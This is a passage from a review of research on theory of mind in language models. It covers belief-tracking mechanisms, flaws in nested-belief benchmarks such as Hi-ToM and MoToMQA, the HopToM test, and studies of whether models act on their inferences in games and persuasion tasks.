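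Models still differ widely when one player knows more than the other. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) had pairs of identical models try to pick the same word without communicating. When only one player knew the other's identity, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time, while most of the other models reached the expected answer in 20–30% of games. The game also requires models to act on their inferences, so a model that failed might still have been able to answer a direct question about what its partner knew.

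Results on second-order beliefs are more mixed. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) describes a study that compared 11 models with children aged seven to ten. GPT-4 and some others did better than the children on first-order false beliefs, but models were less accurate on second-order ones. However, Street and colleagues gave GPT-4 their own test of higher-order questions and found that the model matched adults.

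### How a model looks up a belief

A language model splits text into tokens, which are roughly words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers that represents what the model has computed for that token so far. Components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Researchers can run a model on two stories, transfer some of these numbers from one run to the other, and see how the answer changes.

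Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) did this in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. Their stories are very simple. In one, from their summary *LLMs use Lookbacks to solve simple Theory of Mind tasks*, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains. In the version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, they found the following steps:

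1. In layers 20 to 34, the model labels characters and objects by order of appearance. Bob is the first character and Carla the second, and the bottle is the first object and the cup the second.
2. By layers 33 to 38, these labels are also present at the matching drink. The token "coffee" carries "second character" and "second object", along with its own label, "second drink".
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, their labels reach the last token of the prompt. The model looks back for the drink with the same two labels and retrieves "second drink", but not yet the word itself.
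4. Between layers 52 and 56, it looks back again for whatever has the label "second drink", and retrieves "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each of these retrievals a lookback. The model stores one copy of a label next to the information and another where it will need the information later. It then retrieves the information by matching the two copies.

The best evidence for this account is that it correctly predicts an answer that neither story would normally produce. In a second story, Carla fills her cup with tea first, and then Bob fills his bottle with water. The question is the same, so the answer is "tea". Prakash and colleagues took the numbers at the last token of this run and put them into the run with beer and coffee. After layer 56, this changed the answer to "tea", because the model had already retrieved the word. But between layers 34 and 52, the answer became "beer", because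 the transferred numbers encoded only "first drink" at that stage, and the first drink in the other story was beer.

A third lookback handles whether one character can see another. If the text says that Carla can observe Bob, the model forms a label for this relation in layers 10 to 23. Later tokens use the label in layers 24 to 31 to retrieve information about Bob. Prakash and colleagues copied the relevant activations from a story in which Carla can see Bob into one in which she cannot, and the model's answer about Bob's drink changed from "unknown" to the drink's name. They think the model retrieves Bob's order label, but they cannot confirm this using stories with only two characters.

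These experiments show that the models did not just choose a plausible drink or match the question to a memorised story. The method is less suited to testing how general the ability is. Each experiment used 80 stories that the model already answered correctly, and the text stated explicitly who could see whom. In the main stories, a character who misses an event does not know about it but holds no false belief, though Prakash and colleagues also found the mechanism in a second set of stories.

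### Beliefs, photographs and computer code

Sahin and colleagues extended Debbie Zaitchik's photograph test in November 2026 to ask whether such mechanisms are specific to beliefs. In the belief story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and leaves, and Bob then moves it to Juniper Lane. In the photograph version, someone takes a picture of the truck before it moves. A third version uses a few lines of code in which a variable either keeps an old value or changes along with another variable.

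The main experiments measured how each of the 1,920 attention heads in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model affected its answers. One group of heads, mostly in layers 29 to 35, responded to whether the belief, photograph or code variable was out of date. Another group, in layers 36 to 46, retrieved the answer. The first group's pattern of effects was similar across tasks, with a correlation of 0.76 between the belief and photograph tasks and 0.90 between the belief and code tasks.

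Sahin and colleagues then took the signal for "out of date" from one task and added it to another. The signal from photographs moved answers about beliefs 111% as much as the beliefs task's own signal did, and the signal from code moved them 75% as much. In the other direction, the signal from beliefs had only 36% of the usual effect on code. The tasks therefore share part of their mechanism, but perhaps not all of it.

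Brain studies usually find that the right temporoparietal junction, a region above and behind the right ear, responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs. Sahin and colleagues found no part of the model that deals only with beliefs, although they did not rule one out. A general mechanism can still track beliefs. If a model keeps Alice's outdated information separate from the truck's real location and uses the outdated information to predict where she will go, it has predicted her behaviour from her belief, even if the same attention heads also help it read code.

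However, the mechanism may be too simple for other cases. These stories have only two possible answers, the old value and the new one, and the information changes only once. Suppose Alice sees the truck move to Juniper Lane, and a friend then wrongly tells her that it has gone back to Elm Avenue. A model would have to track a series of changes in her belief. Sahin and colleagues did not test such stories, and they note that because their stories follow a regular format, models could still be relying on abstract templates.

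### Disabling a few parameters

Wu and colleagues looked for the parameters that affect performance on Kosinski's tasks. They estimated how sensitive a model's performance on tasks of this kind is to each parameter, and excluded parameters that also matter for ordinary text. They then replaced the most sensitive ones with an average value. Changing as few as 0.001% of the parameters, or about 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, reduced scores. Llama 3's average fell from 62% to 49%, and a Qwen model's fell from 67% to 43%. Changing random parameters had no such effect.

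These should not be called theory-of-mind parameters, because altering them also made the models worse at repeating a passage word for word, and most did worse on a broad exam of general knowledge. Wu and colleagues traced the damage to rotary position encoding, which many models use to represent the positions of words in a text. Jamba, which does not use it, scored 62% before the change and 63% after. Errors in representing word positions could by themselves lower a model's scores on false-belief stories.

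The reported drops probably also overstate the effect, because Wu and colleagues tried about 25 settings for each model and reported the most harmful one. The averages also hide large differences between tasks. In one Llama model, accuracy on false beliefs about a container's contents rose from 88% to 96%, while accuracy on a version with an open container fell from 41% to 17%. The change may have strengthened a tendency to give the false-belief answer, much like the one Ullman exposed. The experiments by Prakash and colleagues are more informative because the researchers predicted which wrong answer the model would give, not only that it would do worse.

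Prakash and colleagues and Sahin and colleagues studied only first-order questions in these experiments. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* extends the work to nested belief. It reports that belief and reality share one internal "slot", that the model routes information to keep them apart, and that nested belief uses the same slot as first-order belief. This reuse need not cause errors, but a model might put Sally's belief in the slot when the question is what Anne thinks Sally believes.

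## Do tests of nested belief really require nested reasoning?

A question with four "thinks" may not test fourth-order theory of mind. If all the characters watched the object's last move together, they all believe the same thing, and a respondent can answer correctly just by remembering where the object is. A story tests nested reasoning only if its characters have different beliefs, and in many published tests they do not. This flaw has inflated estimates of how deeply both people and language models reason.

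### The claim that models match adults

The claim comes mainly from MoToMQA, the test by Street and colleagues. It has seven stories of about 200 words on subjects such as rivalry at work and marital infidelity. Each story comes with ten true-or-false statements about what the characters think, want or feel, and ten about plain facts to check that respondents have followed the story. In the UK, 29,259 people judged one statement each, while the models judged all of them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to the statements about mental states.

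| Order, counting the respondent | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM (Google) | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| 3 | 95 | 95 | 93 |
| 4 | 73 | 79 | 82 |
| 5 | 82 | 77 | 98 |
| 6 | 93 | 71 | 82 |
| All | 89 | 84 | 90 |

For the last column, Street and colleagues scored the majority's answer to each statement rather than averaging the adults' individual scores. If 60% of people judged a statement correctly, the adults scored 100% on it. Each order has only 14 statements, and GPT-4's lead at order six is not statistically significant.

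Another odd result is that adults did much better at order five than at order four. If depth made the statements hard, scores should fall as the order rises. Street and colleagues suggest that people may switch to a different mental process at order five. Or the number of mental states in a statement may be a poor measure of its difficulty.

*HI-TOM* (Yinghui He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) generates its stories more systematically, with a program. Five characters enter a room and leave one by one, and each may move an object before leaving. In half the stories, characters also lie to one another about where the object is. Each story has five questions, from "Where is it really?" up to a fourth-order question about beliefs. In one story, Emma moves a pear from a red chest to a blue suitcase and leaves the workshop. Charlotte leaves next, then Benjamin. Aiden moves the pear to a crate and leaves,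 and Isabella moves it back to the chest.

GPT-4 answered about 59% of the questions correctly. He and colleagues also used a stricter score, which counts an answer only if the model also got every lower-order question about that story right. By this measure, accuracy fell from nearly perfect at order zero to nearly zero at fourth order. 60% of GPT-4's fourth-order answers simply repeated its first-order answer, although the correct answers to the two questions match only 22% of the time. Models have since improved so much that GPT-5.4 answered every Hi-ToM question correctly using the procedure of Lei and colleagues, which builds one character's version of the story inside another's.

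### Counting the events behind a question

*Beyond Belief Nesting* (Shanshan You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check how much nested reasoning a question requires. Its example is "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" We can ask this about two short stories in which everyone in the room knows who else is there.

In the first story:

1. Dan puts the cake in a box while Amy, Ben and Carol watch.
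2. Amy moves it to the oven while the other three watch.

In the second story:

1. Dan puts the cake in a box while Amy, Ben and Carol watch, and then he leaves.
2. Carol moves it to the fridge while Amy and Ben watch, and then she leaves.
3. Ben moves it to the cupboard while Amy watches, and then he leaves.
4. Amy moves it to the oven.

We add one person to the question at a time, and each time look for the latest event that determines the answer. An event can determine what Amy thinks Ben thinks only if Amy knows about it and believes that Ben knows about it too.

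| Part of the question | First story | Second story |
|---|---|---|
| Where does Amy think the cake is? | event 2, oven | event 4, oven |
| Where does Amy think Ben thinks it is? | event 2, oven | event 3, cupboard |
| Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks it is? | event 2, oven | event 2, fridge |
| Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks it is? | event 2, oven | event 1, box |

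The effective order is the number of different events in the column, which is one for the first story and four for the second. In symbols, if the question names a chain of k people and s₁ to s_k are the events that settle its successive parts, the effective order r is:

r = |{s₁, s₂, …, s_k}|

The effective order r can never exceed k. When r equals k, each layer of the question has its own event, and You et al. say the question has full effective order.

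### How the published tests fare

You et al. calculated r for the highest-order questions in three tests with program-generated stories. ToMi is an older test of second-order belief. The figures for ExploreToM cover only its questions about locations.

| Test | Highest order | Questions | Average effective order | Share with full effective order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 2 | 1,998 | 1.36 | 36.2% |
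| ExploreToM | 2 | 3,298 | 1.07 | 6.6% |
| Hi-ToM | 4 | 120 | 2.07 | 2.5% |

Most of ExploreToM's second-order questions are therefore difficult for some reason other than a second layer of belief. In Hi-ToM, only three of the 120 fourth-order questions have an effective order of four, and 89 have an effective order of one or two.

Hi-ToM's questions can require fewer layers of reasoning than their wording suggests, for three reasons. In 54% of cases, two people in the chain rely on the same event, as in the first cake story. In another 33%, people leave at different times but nothing relevant happens in between. In the pear story, for example, Emma, Charlotte and Benjamin leave one after another, but the pear stays in the suitcase until all three have gone, so a third-order question about them has an effective order of one. In the remaining 13%, a single remark settles several layers at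 once, as when a character tells everyone where the object is.

A high score on Hi-ToM is weak evidence of fourth-order reasoning. For 85% of the fourth-order questions, the correct answer is the object's real location or the answer to a shorter part of the same question, so a model could answer them correctly without fourth-order reasoning. The dataset also has errors. It contains every question twice, with different instructions, and the two copies list different correct answers for 55 of the 120 fourth-order questions.

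MoToMQA was harder to check because its stories are handwritten and have no log of events. You and colleagues used a language model to mark the event behind each layer, so these results are less certain. They first found that the published orders overstate how deeply the statements are nested, even in their wording. Street and colleagues count every mental-state verb, including verbs that aren't nested inside one another. "Ann knows that Bob wants a dog and fears cats" has three such verbs but only two layers. The published order also includes one level for the respondent, so a statement of order six should have five layers, but these statements have only three or four.

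The average effective order of these statements is two, and none has an effective order above three, whatever its published order. For 10 of the 21 true statements with three or more layers, the story states a nested belief outright, so a respondent only has to find the right sentence. GPT-4 and the adults did equally well on MoToMQA, but the test does not show that either can follow five layers of belief.

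### Shortcuts that remain

A question can have full effective order and still be easy to answer. In the second cake story, Dan himself thinks the cake is in the box, so a respondent who ignores Amy, Ben and Carol still answers correctly. The third-order question about Murat's chocolate has the same flaw.

To remove this shortcut, we could have Dan secretly watch through the window as Carol moves the cake to the fridge. He now thinks it is in the fridge, but the others don't know that he saw, so the correct answer is still the box. A respondent can still get this right by working out only where Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is, since that is also the box.

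A respondent may also not need to go through the layers at all, because only the last row of the table determines the answer. Looking for the last move that all four people watched together gives the answer immediately, without considering where Amy thinks the cake is or where she thinks Ben thinks it is. You and colleagues acknowledge that effective order does not establish how much computation a question requires or rule out coinciding answers. A low effective order shows that a question is too easy, but a question with a high effective order may still be easy.

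Psychologists had already found such shortcuts in tests for adults. In *Is Recursive "Mindreading" Really an Exception to Limitations on Recursive Thinking?*, Wilson, Hruby and colleagues (2023) examined a nine-layer true-or-false question whose correct answer is "false". They shortened it in all 16 possible ways by cutting layers from either the start or the end. Fourteen of the shortened versions also have the answer "false", so someone who gives up after two layers will probably be marked correct.

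Wilson and colleagues then wrote stories in which most shortened versions of the question lead to a wrong answer. In one, Peter leaves a drawing in a little box and goes indoors. His sister Mary hides it behind a bush, and the wind blows it under the car. It later ends up in Peter's bedroom, and each family member has missed a different part of its journey. The answer to "Where does Peter think Mary thinks Mum thinks Dad thinks Gran thinks it is?" is the little box. Gran thinks the drawing is in the study, and Dad thinks that Gran thinks it is in the kitchen. Someone who starts from Gran and stops before reaching Peter therefore picks a wrong place, which differs depending on where they stop. But someone who starts from Peter and stops after Mum or Dad still gets the right answer. Wilson and colleagues could not fix this without making the story much longer.

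Adults answered 80% of fifth-order questions correctly on the older stories but only 17% on the new ones. Choosing at random among the seven options would give 14%. The story stayed on the screen, so forgetting it cannot explain the difference. A second group scored 15%. A third group scored 45% after Wilson and colleagues offered £10 for a perfect result, suggested pen and paper, and asked easier questions before the fifth-order one. The experiment cannot separate the effects of the money and the help.

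Each group had only about 30 people, and the new stories are more complicated, so removing the shortcuts may not explain the whole drop. Even in the third group, most people answered the first- and second-order questions about both stories correctly, but not the deeper ones.

### Harder questions for models

You and colleagues built a test called HopToM, deciding who would know what before writing each story. They made ten plots, created ten versions of each with different names, objects and settings, and wrote every version as both prose and dialogue. The plots include secret observation, lies, mistaken impressions and news that arrives late. Each of the 200 texts has five questions with full effective order, one at each order from first to fifth. It also has four control questions that use similar wording but lose some of their layers or share an answer with a simpler question. In total,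 there are 1,000 full-order questions, which You and colleagues call certified, and 800 controls. Models must write their own answers rather than choose from a list.

In September 2026, You and colleagues tested GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They first asked for direct answers, then for step-by-step reasoning, and finally let the models use extended thinking, which means working through a problem at length before answering. The table gives the percentage of certified questions that the models answered correctly. The step-by-step results cover only the prose stories.

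| Order | GPT-6 Sol, direct | Average of four models, direct | Average, step by step | Average, extended thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 92.0 | 73.5 | 90.3 | not reported |
| Second | 62.0 | 44.6 | 62.0 | not reported |
| Third | 58.5 | 43.6 | 49.8 | not reported |
| Fourth | 32.5 | 20.0 | 39.3 | 60.5 |
| Fifth | 36.0 | 21.9 | 34.8 | 57.9 |

When models answer directly, their average accuracy falls from 73.5% on first-order questions to 20.0% on fourth-order ones. Extended thinking raises the fourth-order figure to 60.5%, so the 20.0% reflects how well the models do without time to work through the story, rather than the limit of what they can do.

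Extended thinking does not always help this much. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that models trained to reason at length, such as DeepSeek-R1, generally did no better on theory-of-mind tasks than comparable models without that training. Pushing OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason more made them less accurate, while limiting the length of the reasoning improved results. That study tested older models, and its tasks may have had fewer steps than HopToM's deeper questions, so longer reasoning would have helped less.

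The answer format can matter even more than the order of the question. When You and colleagues offered seven options instead of asking for a written answer, Claude Opus 5.5's score on the questions about the prose stories rose from 34% to 92% without extended thinking. GPT-6 Sol's score hardly changed, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell from 36% to 30%. You and colleagues point out that options can contain hints and let a model eliminate wrong answers. But Claude's gain is far too large to come from guessing, and the wrong options can include the answers to shorter parts of the question. Claude can therefore probably work out more than its written answers show.

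Depth is also only part of what makes HopToM hard. On average, models got about a quarter of even the first-order questions wrong. At fourth order, GPT-6 Sol did better on the controls than on the certified questions, but the other three models did badly on both. We can learn little from those three about the effect of extra layers, because the stories were already too difficult for them.

Results from two smaller open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, are clearer evidence that shortcuts matter. Some certified questions still have an answer that matches someone's own belief, the object's real location or the answer to a shorter part of the question. Gemma scored 64% and Qwen3 56% on these questions, but both scored 10% on the certified questions without such a match.

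The slight rise from fourth to fifth order may come from another shortcut. In the certified questions, each added person takes the respondent back to an earlier event, as in the second cake story, so the answer to the deepest question lies near the beginning of the story. A model that just names an early location will sometimes be right. HopToM also covers only definite beliefs about a particular thing in a written story. It leaves out uncertainty, partial trust and beliefs that people infer from indirect clues.

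### What "human level" means

You and colleagues also gave three of their stories to 20 people from a Chinese online survey panel. The participants answered 58% of the certified questions correctly at first order, 32% at second, 58% at third, and about 9% at fourth and fifth combined. At fourth order, they answered 42% of the control questions correctly, compared with 7% of the certified ones.

The participants could not reread a story while answering, whereas the models had the full text, so some of the participants' errors may be failures of memory. Street and colleagues found no significant difference between people who could see the story and people who could not, but MoToMQA's stories are short and its questions are shallower than they look. Wilson and colleagues' results are more relevant because their participants could reread the story as often as they liked, and most still failed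 at fifth order. Both studies used few stories, so the exact percentages could easily change with different ones.

Other evidence suggests that people can do much better. *Does reading words help you to read minds?*, a comparison of people with GPT-3, reports that people can follow up to seven layers of belief, even by a stricter measure than earlier studies used. The study builds on a 2015 experiment by Cathleen O'Grady and colleagues. Wilson and colleagues argue that shortened reasoning would also give the right answer to more than half of the questions in that experiment and a related one. How deeply people can reason about nested beliefs is therefore still disputed.

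"Human level" is a poor standard until that dispute is settled, because human scores range from about 90% on MoToMQA to about 9% on HopToM's deepest questions. A model can match adults on MoToMQA with much shallower reasoning than the published orders suggest. On HopToM, the four models with extended thinking did far better than the 20 human participants but still got about 40% of the fourth- and fifth-order questions wrong. A model's accuracy on questions with a known effective order is more informative than whether it beats people who may have been guessing or forgotten the story.

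### Answering for a shorter chain

When a model gets a nested question wrong, it often gives the correct answer to a shorter one. In the second cake story, it would answer "fridge", where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks the cake is. In 2023, He et al. saw GPT-4 skip layers in its written reasoning. You et al. found that 75% of Gemma's wrong answers at fourth order, and 50% of Qwen3's, matched the answer to a shorter part of the question. At second order, most of the two models' wrong answers were the last-named person's own belief. Most of the wrong answers from the five- and six-year-olds asked about Murat's chocolate were of the same kind.

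These counts are weaker evidence than they seem. HopToM's stories mention at least six possible answers to each question, and a fourth-order question has up to three shorter parts, each of which may have its own wrong answer. A model that picked a wrong place at random could match one of those wrong answers about half the time, as Qwen3 did.

To find out where the answers came from, You and colleagues hid one paragraph of the story at a time from the part of the model that reads the question and produces the answer, and measured how much less likely the original answer became. When the model had been right, hiding the paragraph with the event that settles the full question made the answer more than 100,000 times less likely. Hiding a paragraph that settles only a shorter part of the question made little difference.

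When the model gave the answer to a shorter part, the pattern was reversed. Hiding the paragraph behind that shorter part had the largest effect in 81% of Gemma's cases and 90% of Qwen3's, while hiding the paragraph that held the correct answer had almost no effect. The models had relied on the wrong paragraph rather than misinterpreting the right one.

Part of this result is unsurprising, since a paragraph that supports the answer "fridge" usually mentions the fridge. The experiment shows which event the model used but not why, so it does not show that the model first worked out what Carol thinks and then failed to take the next step to Dan.

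Another experiment suggests the models may not work through the chain person by person. You and colleagues took pairs of third-order questions that differ in one name and copied the model's internal activity from one question to the other. Information about the changed name went almost directly from that name to the end of the prompt, with little sign of passing through the other people in the chain. A model that searches for a single event matching all the names would behave like this, much as Llama 3 looks up a drink by matching the labels of a character and a cup. However, You and colleagues note that their experiments do not rule out nested representations, and they have studied only these two open models in this way.

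## Do models act on what they infer about others?

A model can answer a question about someone's beliefs correctly and then ignore those beliefs when choosing what to do. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) had language models play a hundred rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. The models soon predicted that move almost every time, but many kept choosing rock, paper and scissors about equally often.

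Riemer and colleagues distinguish literal theory of mind, which is predicting what others will do, from functional theory of mind, which is adapting to them, and argue that most benchmarks measure only the first. Measuring prediction is usually enough when psychologists test people, because a rock-paper-scissors player who expects rock will play paper. Language models act on their predictions much less consistently, which van Duijn and colleagues call a "knowing-doing gap".

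### Predicting a move and responding to it

In these experiments, the literal score is the percentage of the opponent's moves that the model predicts correctly. The functional score is the model's regret, which is the reward that the best strategy against this opponent would have earned, minus the reward that the model earned:

Δ = Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

Here r*ₜ is the best strategy's reward in round t, rₜ is the model's, and the sum runs over all rounds. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. A player who chooses at random against a fixed move averages 0 points, and so has a regret of 1 per round. Riemer and colleagues also calculated the regret of a hypothetical player who always makes the best response to the model's predictions.

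| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

In rock, paper, scissors, Llama 2 predicted 97% of its opponent's moves but played hardly better than chance. Choosing evenly among the three moves is the safest strategy against an unknown opponent because nobody can exploit it, but paper is the better choice against one that has played rock fifty times in a row. The DeepSeek model, which was trained to reason step by step, predicted only 64% of the moves but played almost perfectly, so a test of literal theory of mind would have underrated it. It did much worse against an opponent that reacted to its moves,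 with a regret of 0.91 per round.

Riemer and colleagues tested whether poor prediction was the problem by telling a newer model, Llama 3 70B, what its opponent was about to play. Its regret was still 0.24, no better than the 0.21 it achieved by reasoning step by step without this information. Telling it to maximise its reward reduced its regret to 0.15, and then removing the payoff table reduced it to 0.10. Since a player who already knows the opponent's next move doesn't need theory of mind to beat it, the remaining errors must come from something else. Riemer and colleagues suspect that the models have trouble reasoning about payoffs in a long prompt.

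The opponent in rock, paper, scissors also has no beliefs worth modelling. The simple learning program only counts how often each move has occurred, yet it predicts the opponent's moves better than any of the language models. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they define functional theory of mind by how well an agent adapts, not how it does so. The stricter definition requires attributing mental states, so under it the game can show that a model fails to use a prediction, but not that it fails to use a belief it attributes to its opponent.

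They also propose a way to measure how much a game rewards adapting to a partner. They find the best strategy against one partner, play it against another, and calculate the average regret. Paper is the best response to a partner who always plays rock. Its regret is 0 against rock, 1 against paper and 2 against scissors, for an average of 1 point per round. In a game where one strategy is best against everyone, the average would be 0, and even perfect play would give no evidence about theory of mind.

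Rocca and colleagues recommend richer games such as Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a few short hints. A player who hears that one of their cards is red has to work out why their partner chose to tell them. Rocca and colleagues suggest that developers could also train models on such games, and mention LLM-Hanabi, a version that Liang and colleagues published in 2025. An experimenter could compare literal and functional theory of mind by asking the player what the hint meant and then seeing whether they play the card.

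### Deciding whether to think about another mind

*Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) divides reasoning about other minds into two steps. An agent first decides whether to think about what others believe, and how many layers deep to go. It then works out their beliefs at that depth. An agent can go wrong at the first step by thinking about other minds unnecessarily or not deeply enough, and at the second by reasoning badly.

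How deeply an agent should reason about others' beliefs depends on the situation. Drivers at a green light can rely on a shared rule without considering what other drivers believe. In a competition, someone who never considers an opponent's beliefs may fall for a bluff. Reasoning too deeply takes time and effort, and can lead an agent to see hostile intentions in a partner who is only trying to help.

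A question such as "Where does Anne think Sally will look?" tells the respondent how many layers of belief to consider. Wagner and colleagues tested this by asking models for that number, called the order, for 100 questions from Hi-ToM, a test with up to four layers. GPT-4o got 92% right, and all of them when it reasoned step by step. It did equally well without seeing the stories, so the wording of the question was enough. Its predecessor, GPT-4, had done much worse at answering the questions. Wagner and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in working out what the characters believe, and that the test barely measures whether a model can decide how many layers to consider.

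The experiment does not show that GPT-4o can choose a suitable depth of reasoning on its own. Most of Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions need fewer layers than their wording suggests, so a model that reports four has only counted the nested beliefs in the question. To test the first step, a task must leave the agent to notice that somebody else's knowledge matters.

### Finding out what a listener wants

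*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) uses a persuasion game, MindGames, to test the kind of planning that Grace needed to get Harold to his lunch. A persuader and a listener discuss three proposals, each of which may affect three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust. The persuader knows all nine effects and wants the listener to choose a particular proposal. The listener does not know four of them and has its own likes and dislikes.

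Suppose the persuader wants proposal A and cannot lie. The listener dislikes fast development, wants more public trust, and currently prefers proposal C. It will switch to A if it learns that A would slow development and C would speed it up. But if the persuader also reveals that proposal B would slow development and increase public trust, the listener will choose B. The persuader therefore fails if it reveals either nothing or everything.

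The listener is a program that always picks the best proposal given what it knows. It answers questions truthfully but never volunteers information. The persuader can see what the listener knows and wants in the "revealed" version of the game, but has to ask in the "hidden" version. A persuader that revealed six facts at random would succeed about 7.5% of the time.

In the hidden version, 124 people won 29% of their games, 11 percentage points more than OpenAI's o1-preview (p = 0.006). In the revealed version, o1-preview won 78% of its games and people won 22%. The model could therefore work out which facts to reveal once it knew the listener's mental state. In the hidden version, it often didn't try to learn the listener's mental state. It revealed an average of 2.3 facts in its first message, compared with 0.5 for people, and asked fewer questions.

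The hidden version also requires more planning and memory, so a low score could have several causes. Moore and colleagues tried to narrow them down by changing the instructions, with 20 games for each change. When given a hint that the persuader might want to ask about preferences, o1-preview asked more often but did not win more often. After it saw a transcript of a successful game, it won 60% of the time. When it had to choose on every turn between asking for information and revealing some, it won 80% of the time, about as often as in the revealed version.

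In that last version, the model still had to ask the right questions, remember the answers and use them to choose what to reveal, so limited memory is unlikely to explain its original failure. It seems to have had most of the necessary abilities but not the plan of learning about the listener first, which is close to a failure at Wagner and colleagues' first step. However, listing "ask" on the menu revealed much of that plan. The menu also replaced free text with a fixed format, which may have prevented misunderstandings, since GPT-4o normally classified each message for the listener.

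Models without training in step-by-step reasoning had a different problem. With some of the new instructions, they asked about everything the listener knew and wanted in up to 100% of games, but they still did not win more often. They also won at most 20% of games in the revealed version, so they could not use the information even when they had it.

Moore and colleagues conclude that people have a causal model of other minds that language models lack. People's behaviour in the revealed version casts some doubt on this. They often asked the listener what it knew and wanted even though the answers were on the screen, and they won no more often than in the hidden version. Some of their questions may therefore have come from a habit that is useful in ordinary conversation rather than from a plan. People's results also varied widely, from winning every game to winning none.

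### Persuading people instead of a program

A follow-up, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), tested a later OpenAI model, o3, first with the same program and then with human listeners. In one experiment, people were assigned preferences and earned a bonus for choosing the proposal that best matched those preferences. In another, they acted on their own views. The table gives the percentage of games that persuaders won.

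| Listener | People, hidden | o3, hidden | People, revealed | o3, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 29 | 6 | 22 | 65 |
| People with assigned preferences | 34 | 51 | 35 | 66 |
| People with their own views | 37 | 43 | 54 | 94 |

In the hidden version, o3 did no better than chance at persuading the program. It persuaded people at least as well as human persuaders did, although its leads in the two hidden versions are not statistically significant. It did so without asking more questions, averaging only 0.4 per game in the hidden version with people who had assigned preferences. The same messages would have persuaded the program in just 2% of those games.

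People were easier to persuade than the program, partly because they cooperated. Some volunteered what they wanted, for example by asking which option was best for the environment. When two proposals looked equally good, the program stuck with its first choice, while people may have chosen the one the persuader seemed to want. But o3 did not talk people into bad decisions. In the experiment with assigned preferences, listeners never made a worse choice than the program would have with the same information. When people acted on their own views, persuaders could also win by changing how much the listener cared about something.

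These percentages are rough, because Moore and colleagues dropped more than half of the games that used people's own views, mostly because the listener's first choice did not match their survey answers, and the 94% comes from only 18 games. Even so, success at persuading people is poor evidence of theory of mind, because a persuader can win without finding out what the listener thinks. Human persuaders did this too. Their messages in the hidden version with assigned preferences would also have persuaded the program only 2% of the time.

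Drawing the opposite conclusion from o3's failure with the program is just as risky. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the failure could reflect limits in planning, memory or keeping track of what o3 knew, or a poor fit with a listener that gives so little feedback. They did not repeat the menu experiment with o3, so it's not clear whether it would have recovered as o1-preview did.

### Choosing the same word without talking

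In the word-matching game by Rocca and colleagues, two players choose from the same four words without talking to each other. They need a Schelling point, an option that stands out enough for each to expect the other to choose it. In one example, the players are a tailor and a surgeon, and the words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The best choice depends on who knows what, and the instructions tell both players this.

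| Who knows the other's profession | Expected word | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| both | stitches | it suits both professions |
| only the tailor | scalpel | the surgeon cannot know that "fabric" or "stitches" would suit the other player |
| neither | bicycle | it has no connection with either profession |

The versions differ in how much theory of mind they require. When both players know each other's profession, a model can find "stitches" by looking for a word that goes with both, without considering what anybody knows. When only the tailor knows, the surgeon can succeed by choosing the word closest to surgery. Only the tailor has to recognise that the surgeon lacks this information and give up the more obvious choices. Consistent with this, most failures in that version came from the tailor, who chose "fabric" or "stitches".

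The version in which neither player knows was the hardest. With a general prompt, most models almost always failed. When the prompt told them to think about what the other player knew, they reached the expected word in 10–30% of games, a little above the 6% that two players choosing at random would achieve. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was nearly perfect in the other two versions, also struggled here without that instruction.

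As with o1-preview and the menu, a strong model did better when the prompt told it to consider the other player. This again suggests that the model failed to start thinking about the other player, more than that it was unable to. But "stitches" is a defensible answer as well as "bicycle". The players do not know how the list was made, and "stitches" stands out because it is linked to both "fabric" and "scalpel". Two players could therefore fail to match because they have different but reasonable ideas about which word is most obvious.

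Rocca and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro classify the reasoning that models wrote before choosing, to separate errors about what players knew from errors of strategy. In many failed games, the model was wrong about what the other player knew, or ignored it. In many others, it described both players' knowledge correctly and still chose badly, which is a clearer example of the knowing-doing gap. This evidence depends on the written reasoning, which may not reflect how the model chose.

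The study is also small, with only ten scenarios, so each model played ten games for each combination of version and prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first, but it also wrote the scenarios and judged the reasoning, which may have given it an advantage. The study has no human results for comparison.

### Working together in a house

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is a more demanding test. Groups of two to four agents, usually three, share a simulated house and have to do things such as move objects and open cupboards. Each agent has private information, cannot enter certain rooms and can send only a few messages. The 300 tasks are split evenly between a standard set and a hard set. A planning program checks that each task can be completed by some sequence of actions and messages.

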